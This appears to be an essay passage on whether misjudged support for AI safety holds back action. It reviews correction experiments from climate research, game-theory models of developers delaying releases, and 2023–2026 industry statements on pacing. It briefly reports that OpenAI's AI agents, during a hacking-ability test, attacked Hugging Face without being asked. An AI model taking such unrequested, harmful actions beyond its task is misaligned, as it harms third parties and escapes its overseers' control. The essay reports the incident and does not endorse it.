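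Some readers doubted that many advocates hold back because they lack courage. Others thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. A confident manner may work well only for someone who can answer the questions that follow.

The more basic objection is that both men rely on selected anecdotes. Suppose three strangers in ten take the danger seriously when Critch describes it, and the other seven politely change the subject. Nearly all of his long and memorable conversations will be with the three. Some listeners who are unconvinced may also nod along, since agreeing with an enthusiastic stranger is easier than arguing. Critch and Soares have also spent years explaining the subject, and others might do less well with the same audience. Claims about what laboratory leaders say in private are open to a similar objection, since the people who repeat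 them choose which conversations to report.

The pessimists' evidence is no better, because a researcher who was laughed at once may have stopped raising the subject and so wouldn't find out if people's reactions had changed. We can't tell from either side's stories how the public as a whole would react, or how far safety researchers in general misjudge that reaction.

Pollsters could measure that misjudgement fairly easily by sending safety researchers the questions before a national poll on AI risk and asking them to predict the results. A well-run poll would be a much better benchmark than the 5% of NLP researchers who answered the 2022 survey, because pollsters would choose a sample to represent the whole public. Testing Soares's claim about shame would require an experiment in which actors deliver the same warning confidently to a randomly chosen half of the listeners and apologetically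 to the rest. If both groups took the warning equally seriously, advocates would have less reason to worry about their manner and more reason to work on what they say.

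## Whether correcting beliefs about others changes what people do

Suppose the engineer who wanted six more weeks of testing learns that 70% of her colleagues want them too. If she now speaks up at the release meeting, her mistaken belief probably kept her quiet before. If she still says nothing, the cause was probably something else, such as fear of her manager. The argument that misjudged support makes AI less safe depends on people fairly often speaking up once they learn that others agree with them. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI, mostly from studies of climate change and of policies to protect future generations.

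### How a correction experiment works

Surveys alone can't show that beliefs about others affect what people do, since people also base their guesses about others on their own views. In Law and colleagues' study of future generations, a fifth of the people who estimated public support were exceptionally concerned about people in the distant future. On average, they guessed that 52% of Americans supported each proposal, while the rest guessed 39%. Their concern could be a cause or a result of their higher guesses.

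A correction experiment gets round this problem with random assignment:

1. Everyone guesses how many people support a proposal.
2. A randomly chosen half see the true figure.
3. Everyone guesses again.
4. Everyone says whether they support the proposal, or gets a chance to do something about it.

If the two halves differ at step 4 by more than chance would explain, seeing the figure caused the difference. Step 3 shows whether people believed the figure. If their guesses didn't change, unchanged behaviour isn't evidence either way about whether beliefs about others affect what people do.

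If people's guesses about others have changed, researchers can estimate how much that change affects behavior. Suppose seeing the true figure raises the average guess of support by 20 points and the share of people who sign a petition by 4 points. Each extra 10 points of perceived support then adds 2 points to the share who sign. This calculation assumes that the figure affects people only by changing what they believe about others, but participants might also take it as a hint about the answer the researchers want.

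The effect of correcting beliefs may not be proportional to the size of the correction. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 70 privately want a delay. Of those 70, 20 would say so whatever their colleagues thought, 30 would say so only if they thought at least half the staff agreed, and 20 would never say so. If everyone guesses that support is 30%, 20 people speak up. A memo that raises the guess to 45% doesn't change that number, but one that raises it to 55% brings it to 50. An experiment with the first memo would show no effect, even though 30 people were staying quiet because of what they believed about their colleagues.

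### Protecting future generations

Americans had underestimated support for each of Law and colleagues' 20 proposals by at least 28 points. To test whether correcting this error made a difference, the researchers chose ten proposals that people had misjudged especially badly. They recruited 796 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed half of them bar charts of the true figures.

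Among those who saw the charts, the average guess rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. The average in the other half was 50.3%. People who saw the charts were also more supportive themselves, averaging 5.03 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support), compared with 4.71 for the rest. The difference was 0.32 points (95% confidence interval: 0.20 to 0.44). Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived support therefore seems to add about 0.12 points to a person's own support.

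The effect is clear, but it appeared in survey answers that people gave minutes after seeing the charts. Nobody had to sign or pay for anything. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were hoping for, since the charts showed large majorities supporting each proposal just before participants gave their own view.

The true figures were also bound to be encouraging, because the researchers chose popular proposals and used a scale with no neutral answer. None of the proposals concerned AI specifically, and many voters may have firmer views about a retirement age for judges than about how to test a language model.

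The team tested the bar charts only on Prolific, and another of its experiments gives a reason to expect a smaller effect in the wider public. In that experiment, participants read about a child who might one day cut herself on broken glass, then wrote about what they could do for future people. This raised support for the proposals by 0.21 standard deviations in a Prolific sample, but by only 0.06 in a nationally representative one, where the effect was statistically significant only after adjusting for demographics.

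### Opinions about climate change

People misjudge support for climate policies by about as much. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) compared the guesses of 6,119 Americans with polls that used the same wording. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the four policies, including a carbon tax and a Green New Deal, but the average guesses were between 37% and 43%. Guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, although 75% would have been much closer to actual support. People answering 50% because they had no idea can't explain the cluster at 25%.

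An early experiment suggested that correcting such errors could help. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found that the public in the United States and China, and political and intellectual elites in the United States, mostly underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. When participants updated their beliefs about others, their own support for climate policies rose. Mildenberger and Tingley argue that these beliefs matter most when acting requires personal sacrifice and works only if many others act too. Someone who thinks few others will join a campaign has little reason to give up her weekends for it, even if she cares about the cause.

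A larger study, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries in the autumn of 2022. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens thought humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average error ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then reminded everyone of their own guess and told a random half the true figure for their country, taken from an earlier poll.

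Among participants who believed in human-caused climate change, learning the true figure had at most a slight effect on whether they would share their opinion with strangers. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations (90% credible interval −0.02 to 0.11). If half of a group would otherwise speak up, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 52%. Learning the figure didn't make people more willing to change how they live or more likely to want their government to prioritise climate change. Those two estimates were precise enough to rule out effects much larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

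One possible explanation is that people ignored the figure, so Geiger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with 219 Brazilians. Believers who were told that 88% of Brazilians agreed with them then guessed that 73% did, on average, compared with 64% among believers who hadn't seen the figure. This suggests that people took some notice of the figure, but it moved their guesses less than half of the way to the truth.

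The figure also hardly changed what participants in the main study expected others to do. Those who saw it guessed that about 1.5 percentage points more of their fellow citizens would change their lifestyles, but neither this difference nor a similar one about government action was statistically significant. An engineer might likewise learn that 88% of her colleagues think advanced AI could be dangerous and still assume hardly any of them would accept a delay.

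Messages about what scientists think show a similar pattern. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations but their support for public action by only 0.02.

### Donations

Some experiments have measured donations as well as opinions. The most encouraging is *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024). The economists asked a representative sample of 8,000 US adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity, according to a summary from the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), *How social norms affect people's willingness to fight climate change* (2021). Participants greatly underestimated how many Americans try to fight climate change and how many think others should.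 Correcting these underestimates made participants more willing to act and more supportive of climate policies.

Jaraite and Kajackaite got a different result from an online experiment in the United States. They told participants how many Americans supported a carbon tax and then measured donations to an organisation that lobbies for climate policies. The information made people's beliefs more accurate, but donations fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant. Even people who learned that support was higher than they had thought gave no more than before.

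*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), an article on the news site Carbon Brief, describes one of the surveys in which the psychologist Kevin Tiede and two colleagues tested donations in Germany and the United States. In that survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% did so when they got the chance. Participants guessed that 34% of the others would say yes and that 23% would donate, so they were nearly right about what people would say but overestimated how many would donate by 19 percentage points. Correcting the second error means telling people that fewer others donate than they thought.

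In two later experiments, the researchers told one group that 68% of people were willing to contribute, told another that 4% had donated, and gave a third no figure. People who saw the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate, but donations did not obviously differ among the three groups. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, a preprint of the research, concludes that pluralistic ignorance about climate may matter less than researchers had thought.

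That conclusion may be a little strong, because an experiment with so few donors could easily miss a modest effect. With 700 people in each group and 4% of them donating, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The experiment would probably miss a rise from 4% to 5%, which would mean a quarter more donors. Tiede himself told Milligan that more people might give if they had longer to decide and could choose the cause.

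### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is probably that acting demands more than answering a survey. A person who learns that most others support a policy can easily move her answer slightly towards theirs. Giving away 1% of her income is harder, and she may have reasons for keeping it that have nothing to do with what others think. Tiede told the University of Erfurt, where he works, that practical obstacles and not knowing which measures are effective also hold people back.

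However, Andre and colleagues also asked people to give up money. Their participants may have found this easier because they were dividing $450 that the researchers had offered them, whereas Tiede's had to think about their own household income. According to the version of *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* accepted by *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Andre and colleagues' correction had the strongest effects on people sceptical about climate change. Geiger and colleagues excluded sceptics from their test, so they may have missed the people most likely to respond.

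How closely the information matches the behaviour also matters. Law and colleagues told people how many Americans supported a proposal, then asked whether they supported it themselves. Geiger and colleagues told people how many others believed in human-caused climate change, then asked about lifestyles and government priorities. The first study also shifted people's guesses about others much further. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) review this evidence in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*. They describe it as mixed and note that corrections tend to work best where perception gaps are large.

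Learning that most people share one's view can also have opposite effects on different people. Someone who will help only if others do may start helping, while someone else may decide that the cause has enough supporters without his money. The first person is playing an assurance game and the second a game of chicken, in which each person would contribute if too few others did but would rather hold back if enough others do. If a sample contains both kinds of people, their responses may cancel out, and the average will show no effect even though both responded. This might explain Jaraite and Kajackaite's result, but confirming it would require knowing how each participant saw the situation.

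Finally, people may not trust the figures. The Brazilians who saw 88% and guessed 73% may have doubted the poll or thought that some respondents had only said what sounded good. Staff at an AI company might be even more suspicious if the figure came from management or from a colleague campaigning for a delay.

### What an experiment on AI would measure

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people how many others support AI safety measures changes what they do. The 2026 article that linked perceived attitudes to AI adoption measured intentions to use AI, which is a different outcome.

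Pollsters already have true figures that such an experiment could use. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and 17% chose no regulation when asked to pick between the two. But when the alternative to a ban was required safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. Telling participants that "63% support a ban" would therefore replace one mistaken belief with another. Participants would need to see the same two options that voters saw, both when they guess the result and when they learn it. They would also find a figure easier to believe if it came from a pollster without a position on AI.

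After checking that participants' guesses about others had changed, the researchers would measure several outcomes, starting with those that demand the least of participants. In a study of voters, they could first ask participants in private whether they support safety standards. They could then invite participants to send their representative a message under their own name and to give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for the standards. A second survey some months later would show whether the new beliefs had lasted. How representatives respond to accurate data about their constituents is a separate question.

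An experiment inside an AI company would come closer to the engineer's problem. Researchers would ask staff in private whether they want six more weeks of testing, and what share of their colleagues they think do. They would then randomly assign teams to three groups. The first would learn nothing, the second would get the true figure by private email, and the third would hear it read aloud at a team meeting. Everyone could then sign a request for the delay. If only the third group signed in larger numbers, people would have needed to know both what their colleagues wanted and that their colleagues knew it too.

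Staff could also say how many other signatures they would want to see before adding their own. Those who answer "none" don't need the correction, and those who wouldn't sign regardless of the number need something else, perhaps protection from punishment. Accurate information could sway the people in between, but no one knows how many of them work at AI companies.

Such an experiment would need a lot of people. If 10% of staff would normally sign, a study needs nearly 700 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. It needs more if whole teams hear the figure together, because teammates influence each other. Detecting an effect as small as the one on speaking up about climate change would take more than 6,000 people per group, which is feasible among voters but would be very difficult at a single AI company.

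## How misjudged support could hold back safety investment

AI companies may spend less on safety than the people running them would like, because each wrongly thinks that few of the others would do the same. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers privately prefer to do more safety work than they do now, at least if enough other developers do too.
2. They underestimate how many other developers share this preference.
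3. How much safety work they do depends on that estimate.
4. So they invest less in safety than they would if they knew the truth.

A "developer" here is a company, and its preferences are those of the people who set its budgets and release dates. To test the claim about preferences, one would have to ask those people privately about a specific proposal that includes what competitors would do. A survey of researchers, such as AE Studio's, is a poor substitute because most researchers presumably don't decide when a company releases a model.

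To show that developers underestimate each other's support for safety, researchers would have to ask the same people for their own answers and for estimates of their rivals' answers. Pessimistic estimates alone wouldn't be enough, since an executive who thinks her rivals would never delay may be right. Showing that these estimates affect choices would also take evidence that a developer with a higher estimate would act differently. Experiments that corrected people's estimates on other subjects have had mixed results, and none appears to have tested AI developers.

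Developers could also underinvest in safety for reasons other than misjudging each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, so they may not pay more for a safer one, and that much of the harm from an unsafe one may fall on people who never bought it. A company may also overrate the safety of its own system, in which case it has no reason to delay, no matter how many rivals would do the same.

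### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers must each decide, without consulting the others, whether to delay a release for extra testing. A developer that delays gains 4 if at least six of the other nine also delay. Otherwise it loses 3, because customers go to the rivals that released on time. A developer that releases on time gets 0 whatever the others do.

This is an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that at least six others delay, delaying is worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 3 on average, which is positive when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The table shows how *p* depends on what a developer thinks each rival will do, assuming that the rivals decide independently.

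| Chance that each rival delays | Chance that at least six delay | Average value of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | −2.3 |
| 60% | 48% | +0.4 |
| 80% | 91% | +3.4 |

A developer that thinks each rival has an 80% chance of delaying should delay, and one that thinks the chance is 40% should release. If all ten developers think it is 40%, they all release. None of them sees a rival delay, so they have no reason to think their estimate was wrong.

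Misjudging support matters only if the developer's guess and the true figure fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is about 58%. A developer that guesses 65% when the true figure is 95% still delays, even though its guess is 30 points too low. If it guesses 50% when the true figure is 60%, the error is only 10 points, but the developer releases when it should have delayed.

Assuming that rivals decide independently also makes a large difference. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a government request will lead all its rivals to delay, and that otherwise none will. The chance that at least six delay is then 40% rather than 10%, almost enough to make delaying worthwhile.

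### When releasing pays more

Now suppose that releasing is worth 5 if at least six others delay, because the developer can win customers while most of its rivals are still testing, and is still worth 0 otherwise. Releasing is then better than delaying whether at least six others delay (5 rather than 4) or not (0 rather than −3). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so all ten release and get 0, although they would each get 4 if they all delayed. Telling a developer that every rival wants to delay, or even that every rival will, doesn't give it a reason to delay too.

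A fine for releasing without the extra tests could change this. If the fine is 2, releasing yields 3 when at least six others delay and −2 when they don't. Delaying is then better if the chance that at least six others delay is above one half, so the developers are in an assurance game again and accurate beliefs matter. A fine of more than 3 would make delaying better whatever the others do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* similarly argues that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

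Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as one between rival economies, where each economy's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out disasters, so slowing down for safety can only lower the payoff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma view, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it increases various risks and makes opponents more likely to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game, which it calls a "stag hunt".

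Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady rate. They don't assume either game. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing course alone. When the danger is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which firms that are level with each other hold back so that safety can keep up. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in an assurance game. Underestimating a rival's willingness to slow down could do the most damage in this middle range.

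*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also uses a game in which the outcome depends on how risky unsafe play is. In each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Playing unsafe always earns a player more within a round, but it builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who always play safe do better over the whole race than two who never do.

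So a developer's view of the danger partly determines which game it thinks it is playing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how great the danger is, but real developers may disagree about it or misjudge each other's views. A developer that worries about a disaster but thinks its rival doesn't will expect the rival to race.

### Willing to delay, but waiting for the others

In the assurance game, a developer that is willing to delay may still release. Suppose eight of the ten developers would delay if they expected at least six others to, and the other two will release regardless. Each of the eight thinks few rivals are willing to delay. A researcher then privately tells each of them the true figure.

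Each of the eight now knows that her seven rivals are willing to delay, but she may not know that they have heard the figure too. If she thinks each rival has a 50% chance of delaying, the chance that at least six will is only about 6%, so she releases. Delaying would be worthwhile only if she put each rival's chance at about 74% or more.

Privately telling her that the other seven have also received the figure may not be enough. If she thinks they don't know she has received it, she may expect them to assume she will release. They may assume the same about each other and release too. The same doubt can recur at each further level, such as whether they know that she knows they have the figure. Announcing the figure to everyone together removes all these doubts at once, because it makes the figure common knowledge. A manager could do this with her team's poll by reading the result aloud.

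A public correction makes a joint delay possible but doesn't ensure it. If the eight developers still expect each other to release, each is right to release too. They also need a reason to expect the others to delay, such as a public pledge by each to delay if at least six others do. The pledge doesn't bind a developer who signs it if too few others sign.

The pledge also has to be checkable. Pacing is harder to sustain in a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

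### Who goes first

The eight willing developers each needed six others to join them. In reality, some developers might delay alone, and others only if nearly everyone else did. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's *threshold* as the number or share of others who must act before that person joins them.

His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, so an almost identical crowd produces one rioter instead of 100.

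The same thing could happen with ten developers whose thresholds run from 0 to 9. If the developer with a threshold of 1 needs two others instead, only one developer delays and the other nine release. This doesn't require any misjudgement, because people in Granovetter's model respond to what others do, not to guesses about what they want. But it could easily lead the nine that released to conclude that hardly anyone in the industry wants to delay, even though each of the ten would have delayed if the others had. Conditional pledges would reveal this willingness, since all ten could sign at once without anyone having to go second.

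Real groups may be less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is in the group. For example, a developer that postpones its release because of a software fault might prompt a rival to act if it was waiting for a second company to do so first.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing their reputation against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. Backing a side helps someone's reputation more when more people are expected to back it.

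In one of Kuran's examples, nobody supports the opposition in public, and this is stable as long as people expect its support to be below 20%. If they come to expect more, perhaps because they learn how many others have been hiding their views, the most dissatisfied come forward, and others follow until everyone supports the opposition. In another example, correcting beliefs can't start a revolution, however large the correction. Even if people expected 70% support, only 20% would come forward, so expectations would fall and support would shrink back to nothing.

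A company memo saying that 70% of staff want slower releases could fail in the same way. If only 20% of staff speak up after reading it, their colleagues may decide the memo was wrong.

Kuran assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome, so people consider only their reputation and integrity. This assumption fits an engineer among thousands of employees better than one of ten rival developers, whose decision could determine whether the group reaches the six it needs.

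### Strict and permissive cultures

Granovetter and Kuran treat people's private preferences as fixed. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, let preferences and beliefs about others change over time. They also compare "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish people for breaking them, with more permissive "loose" ones.

In their model, each person can support a new norm (*x* = 1), support the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of

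*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, and *c* is what a person loses by speaking up for either side. The person's own attitude is *y*, and *ỹ* is her estimate of the average attitude. Both run from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new one). The weight *k*₁ measures how much she cares about being true to herself, and *k*₂ measures how much she cares about fitting in. People in strict cultures have a lower *k*₁ and a higher *k*₂.

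Suppose an engineer moderately favours delaying releases for more testing (*y* = 0.5) but thinks her colleagues are equally opposed (*ỹ* = −0.5). Speaking up carries a penalty of 0.2, and she gets no direct benefit from either norm. The table uses invented weights.

| What she does | Permissive company (*k*₁ = 0.6, *k*₂ = 0.4) | Strict company (*k*₁ = 0.3, *k*₂ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for delay | −0.10 | −0.45 |
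| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Argues against delay | −0.30 | +0.05 |

She keeps quiet at the permissive company, but at the strict one she argues against the delay she wants, which misleads her colleagues further. If she learned that her colleagues favour delay as much as she does (*ỹ* = 0.5), she would argue for it at either company.

After each round, people in the model adjust their attitudes and their beliefs about others, partly in response to what they see others do. These beliefs tend to lag behind changes in private attitudes, so a perception gap can open even if everyone speaks honestly. In simulations of 10,000 people, the gap peaked earlier and higher in permissive cultures than in strict ones, where it grew more slowly and lasted longer. The gap eventually disappeared in both, although a silent minority sometimes remained.

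That may take too long to help an AI company. Gavrilets and colleagues show many of their results after 500 steps, where a step is one opportunity for people to act and update their views. If staff had one such opportunity a week, 500 steps would take almost ten years.

When someone breaks the silence at one meeting, the effect may not carry over to the next. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) simulates groups in which everyone starts out silent and takes the silence as the norm. One person who speaks can prompt others to join in, but the misperception returns when the next group forms. This result follows largely from those starting assumptions, but they still fairly describe a release meeting where the manager asks for objections and waits.

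Gavrilets and colleagues based their model's cultural differences on theory and did not fit them to data. They cite the climate survey by Geiger and colleagues as evidence that perception gaps are larger in permissive countries. But across the survey's 55 countries, the unadjusted gaps were, if anything, larger in strict countries. Permissive countries showed larger gaps only after Geiger and colleagues adjusted for differences in actual support.

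Another study, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, found that a message correcting misperceptions raised belief in climate change in permissive cultures but not in strict ones. The difference was small and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The advice that Gavrilets and colleagues draw from the model is also a little inconsistent. For permissive cultures, they say in their opening summary that sharing accurate information works best, but in the abstract they recommend highlighting the benefits of the new norm. For strict cultures, they recommend reducing the penalties for speaking up, through anonymity or legal protection. In the example above, the engineer at the strict company would still argue against the delay even if speaking up carried no penalty, because she would still want to fit in. Anonymity would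 help her only if it also removed the pressure to fit in.

### Which errors push which way

Developers can misjudge how willing people are to accept AI, as well as how much they support safety. The table shows the likely effect of each error on a developer that wants to do what others will support.

| What the developer misjudges | If its estimate is too low | If its estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
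| Others' acceptance of AI | Slower deployment | Faster deployment |
| Others' support for safety | Lower safety investment | Higher safety investment |

Slower deployment doesn't necessarily mean more safety work. Suppose a company finishes a product on 1 March. If it judged people's views correctly, it would test the product for three months and launch on 1 June. Instead, it underestimates support for safety and tests for only one month. It also underestimates how willing customers are to accept AI, so it waits another two months for demand to grow. The product still launches on 1 June, but with a third of the testing.

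The effect on safety investment can also reverse if developers are playing a game of chicken. A developer that overestimates its rivals' support for safety research may leave the work to them, and would spend more if it learned their actual level of support.

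## Whether AI developers have acted on mistaken beliefs about one another

Since 2023, people who run the largest AI companies have said publicly that they fear what they are building, and in 2026 some of them said they wanted to build it more slowly. If they had avoided slowing down because they thought their rivals felt differently, hearing one another say this should have led to longer delays or more spending on safety. This was not an experiment, and a serious security incident happened during the same period, but the order of events makes some explanations more plausible than others.

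### A statement meant to make worry easier to voice

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including top executives of three leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

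The Center, a nonprofit, explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a short statement to help them. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* calls the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders because they had previously expressed their concerns only in private.

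So some people had probably been keeping their worry to themselves, but that doesn't mean they misjudged anyone. An executive might have stayed silent because he correctly expected people to doubt his motives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) soon asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

The signatories also revealed little about what they would do. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that the statement was short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. An executive who read the list of names learned that her rivals worried about extinction, but not whether any of them would postpone a release. Similarly, learning how many others believed in climate change hardly changed what people expected those others to do.

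Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the statement. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how to make stronger ones safe. If he remembers his views correctly, he worried about extinction but didn't want a delay, so a rival who inferred from his signature that he would slow down if others did would have been wrong.

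### What leaders are said to admit in private

Later in 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, made a stronger claim. They wrote that many leaders of AI companies say privately that progress towards AGI should stop "in a saner world", but won't say so in public because it would hurt their ability to race each other. Leahy and Alfour were campaigning for a halt themselves, and nobody else can check their claim because they don't name the leaders or describe the conversations.

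Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the leaders misjudged one another. Leahy and Alfour themselves attribute the silence to competition. Leaders who admitted this to two campaigners may well have admitted it to each other. In that case, outsiders would be the ones who were mistaken, and Leahy and Alfour do describe a mistake of that kind. People often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping, and they blame this on community members who agreed but kept quiet.

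Several people who replied to the essay disputed that account. One wrote that he had never hidden his views. He said he often points out that building AI later and more slowly would be less risky, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another gave rough probabilities of catastrophe: 35% as things stood, 25% if the US government ordered a pause in building larger models, 5% with a good regulator enforcing safety rules, and 3% if the whole world stopped AI progress, including better chips, for at least ten years. Someone with these views would say a pause would help but would campaign for a regulator instead, so Leahy and Alfour could easily have counted such a person as a secret supporter of stopping.

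A third commenter, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, partly agreed with the essay. He guessed that many of them worried most about AI taking over but argued for regulation by talking about biological weapons, because they expected others to take that more seriously. He didn't consider this lying, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on their public statements to learn what they wanted.

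"In a saner world" also leaves open what the leaders would do in the actual world, since someone may want everyone to stop and still think it pointless to stop alone.

### From a dropped pledge to a call for pacing

Leahy and Alfour's newest example of people hiding their views was the AI safety community's public support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies state which safeguards they need before developing more powerful models. One person who replied doubted that such a policy would ever stop a company. He wrote that without objective tests everyone had agreed to, a lab could always argue that the danger was fairly high but that pausing alone wouldn't help.

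In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, a news site, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is close to what the commenter had predicted. Anthropic was evidently acting on a belief that its rivals would carry on without it. Nobody knows whether that belief was right, because Anthropic didn't pause.

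In June, Anthropic published an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and argued that a pause by one company would only change "who the front-runner is" (quoted at second hand in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause together, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Companies would face this legal obstacle even if they knew exactly what their rivals wanted.

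In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A copy of the letter's website made that day lists 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026), including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them.

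Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces their statements. OpenAI said that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took a different view from his chief scientist. On the day the letter appeared, he complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

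Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He writes that two things had convinced him to slow down: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage where OpenAI's did little. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
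2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would take that step too. He added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

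By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who was surprised by the letter?

If employees had been underestimating their colleagues, the letter should have surprised them. It did surprise some people outside the companies, but that doesn't show that employees had misjudged one another. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the letter was strong evidence of more support than he and others had assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose a safer path, largely because of the letter.

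The 70 public comments from signatories give a rough idea of what insiders thought. About 20 mention a race or competition, and only two use the phrase "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China and the United States, realise that the others want to slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

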